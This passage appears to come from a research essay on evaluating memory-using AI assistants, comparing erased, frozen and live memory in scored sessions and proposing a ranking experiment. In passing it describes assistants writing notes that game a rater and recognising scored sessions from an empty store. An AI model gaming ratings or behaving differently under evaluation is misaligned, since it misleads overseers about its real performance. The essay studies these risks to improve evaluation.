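A toy formula shows the conflict. Let g be the difference between live and erased success, so that users lose εg per session on average. Suppose also that bad decisions based on unfamiliar sessions cost u/ε, which shrinks as erasures become more common. The total is

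εg + u/ε,

and it is smallest when ε = √(u/g). With g = 0.30 and an invented u of 0.0012, the best rate is about 0.063. If reliance doubles g to 0.60 and u stays the same, the best rate falls to 0.045. But greater reliance should make an empty store more confusing as well. If u quadruples, the best rate rises to 0.089. Nobody seems to have measured u for a real assistant, so a developer who knows only that reliance has increased doesn't know which way to move.

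The precedents don't help much with choosing a rate, because nobody was relying on the results. Image generators lose their captions in about 10 per cent of training cases, and the phone agent lost its record in half of its attempts. Withholding memory at those rates from live users of the weekly report would lose 300 good reports in every 10,000 sessions at the lower rate and 1,500 at the higher.

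Most of the conflict disappears if practice and measurement happen in different places. The assistant can practise without memory in offline copies and simulated tasks as often as necessary, while the scheduler erases memory in only a few live sessions to check the scores. The practice sessions have to resemble real erasures, or the real ones will be just as unfamiliar to the assistant. Practice should also make the assistant better at working without notes, which reduces g and makes each real erasure less disruptive.

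But g can also shrink because the assistant has stopped making good use of its notes, so the developer should track live and erased success separately. If erased success rises from 0.40 to 0.50 while live success stays at 0.70, practice has helped. If erased success stays at 0.40 while live success falls to 0.60, g has shrunk by the same amount, but users are worse off.

### Memory that is out of date

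A frozen store avoids much of this trouble because the assistant still has notes to read, but it lacks any later updates to the live memory. Suppose the store was frozen in April and the client switches from euros to dollars in May. In the scored session, the assistant follows its note, uses euros, and gets a bad rating, even though following the note would normally be right.

If this happens often, the assistant will learn in training to distrust its notes. If following an outdated note lowers the chance of a good rating by 0.60, and asking the user to confirm a note lowers it by 0.10, asking is better only if more than one note in six is outdated. If 5 per cent of live notes are outdated but 20 per cent of frozen ones are, an assistant trained on frozen sessions will ask its regular clients to confirm everything each week.

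Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, measured how much a fixed memory and a growing one can differ. Each agent started with a small store of examples. One version kept the store unchanged, another saved every task it attempted, and a third saved only the attempts that matched the correct answer closely enough.

| Agent | Fixed store | Saves everything | Saves only good attempts |
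|---|---|---|---|
| Answers questions about health records | 16.89 | 13.04 | 38.86 |
| Plans a car's path | 40.53 | 32.48 | 50.94 |
| Identifies attacks on a network | 60.25 | 60.00 | 63.33 |

Scoring the health-records agent with its original memory store would understate its live task success rate by 22 percentage points for the version that chose its notes well and overstate it by almost 4 points for the version that saved everything. Both versions would get the same score, so a frozen score can't show which one takes better notes.

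Xiong and colleagues attribute the differences to what they call experience-following. When a new task closely resembles a stored one, the agent's output tends to closely resemble the stored output, including its mistakes. The choice of snapshot therefore strongly affects what the assistant does in a scored session. None of the agents ran without memory, so the study can't show how a score with memory erased would compare. Most of its experiments used GPT-4o-mini, which is old and small by 2026 standards, and newer models may copy less.

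The most direct way to address staleness is to use the most recent snapshot that doesn't contain the notes in question. A newer snapshot isn't always better, though, since some of the memories that Dong and colleagues tested did better on unseen tasks partway through the stream than at the end.

Notes can also include the conditions under which they apply. In *COUNTERMEM*, removing these conditions from saved corrections raised the rate of harmful use from 11.8 to 34.2 per cent on tasks that resembled old ones but needed a different answer. A note that reads "euros, as of April" gives the assistant some reason to check the currency again in June, in both live and frozen sessions.

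Compared with erasure, frozen memory reduces three of the problems and adds one:

| Problem | Erased memory | Frozen memory |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant recognises a scored session | An empty store is a strong clue | A slightly old store is a weaker clue |
| The task needs something from memory | No right answer, unless another source supplies it | A right answer, if the snapshot includes it |
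| The situation is unfamiliar | Yes, without practice | Much less so |
| The notes are out of date | No | Yes, and more so with an older snapshot |

Frozen memory doesn't solve the problem of "same as last week" either, because last week's agreement is exactly what the snapshot leaves out.

### A test of the rankings

None of these studies shows at what level of reliance a severed score stops ranking systems correctly. An experiment could find that level, and parts of it already exist. In *Evo-Memory*, Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues (2025) ran more than ten memory methods through the same streams of tasks, on two families of models, and compared them with agents that had no memory. But the agents got feedback on whether their answers were correct, so they had little to gain from notes that only please a rater. *Harness the Memory* (2026), an evaluation of memory agents, reports that its own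 tests leave out work in which later sessions depend on what the agent itself wrote in earlier ones.

The test might go like this:

1. Researchers write chains of tasks like the weekly report. Each task has a result that a program can check, such as correct totals in the right currency, and a separate rating from a judge whom a confident tone can sway.
2. They make versions of each chain with increasing reliance. In the first version, every request states all the facts. In the last, it says only "the usual report", and the facts have to come from notes.
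3. They train eight systems, some on live ratings and some on erased or frozen ones, so that the systems differ both in skill and in the notes they write.
4. They rate each system on the same tasks with erased, frozen and live memory. They also record how often its live reports pass the program's check, without using this for training.

A session scored as if its memory had been erased must have no access to anything saved from earlier sessions. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) gives usable rules for this. Each run gets a new workspace and a new memory location, shares no history or cached files with other runs, and never resumes an earlier session. Afterwards, researchers collect the results but write nothing back that later runs could read.

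Eight systems make 28 pairs. For each pair, the researchers would test whether the erased, frozen and live ratings are each higher for the system whose live reports pass the check more often. A random ranking would agree with the check on about 14 pairs. Because every session runs offline, the researchers can run enough sessions to distinguish systems with similar scores.

If the live ratings favour the wrong system in a pair and the erased ratings favour the right one, erasure has worked as intended. This should happen most often where some systems have learned to write notes that raise their scores. If the erased ratings favour the wrong system, the researchers can give both systems practice without memory and repeat the comparison. If the erased ratings then favour the right system, the cause was unfamiliarity with working without memory. If they don't, the tasks probably needed information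 that only memory could supply, and more practice won't help.

Frozen ratings should keep agreeing with the check at higher levels of reliance on memory than erased ratings do, until the snapshot gets too old. The researchers can test this by repeating the frozen sessions with snapshots from one, five and twenty sessions earlier. A developer could then measure the gap between their own assistant's success with live memory and with erased memory, and see whether the erased ranking was still reliable for systems with a gap that size.
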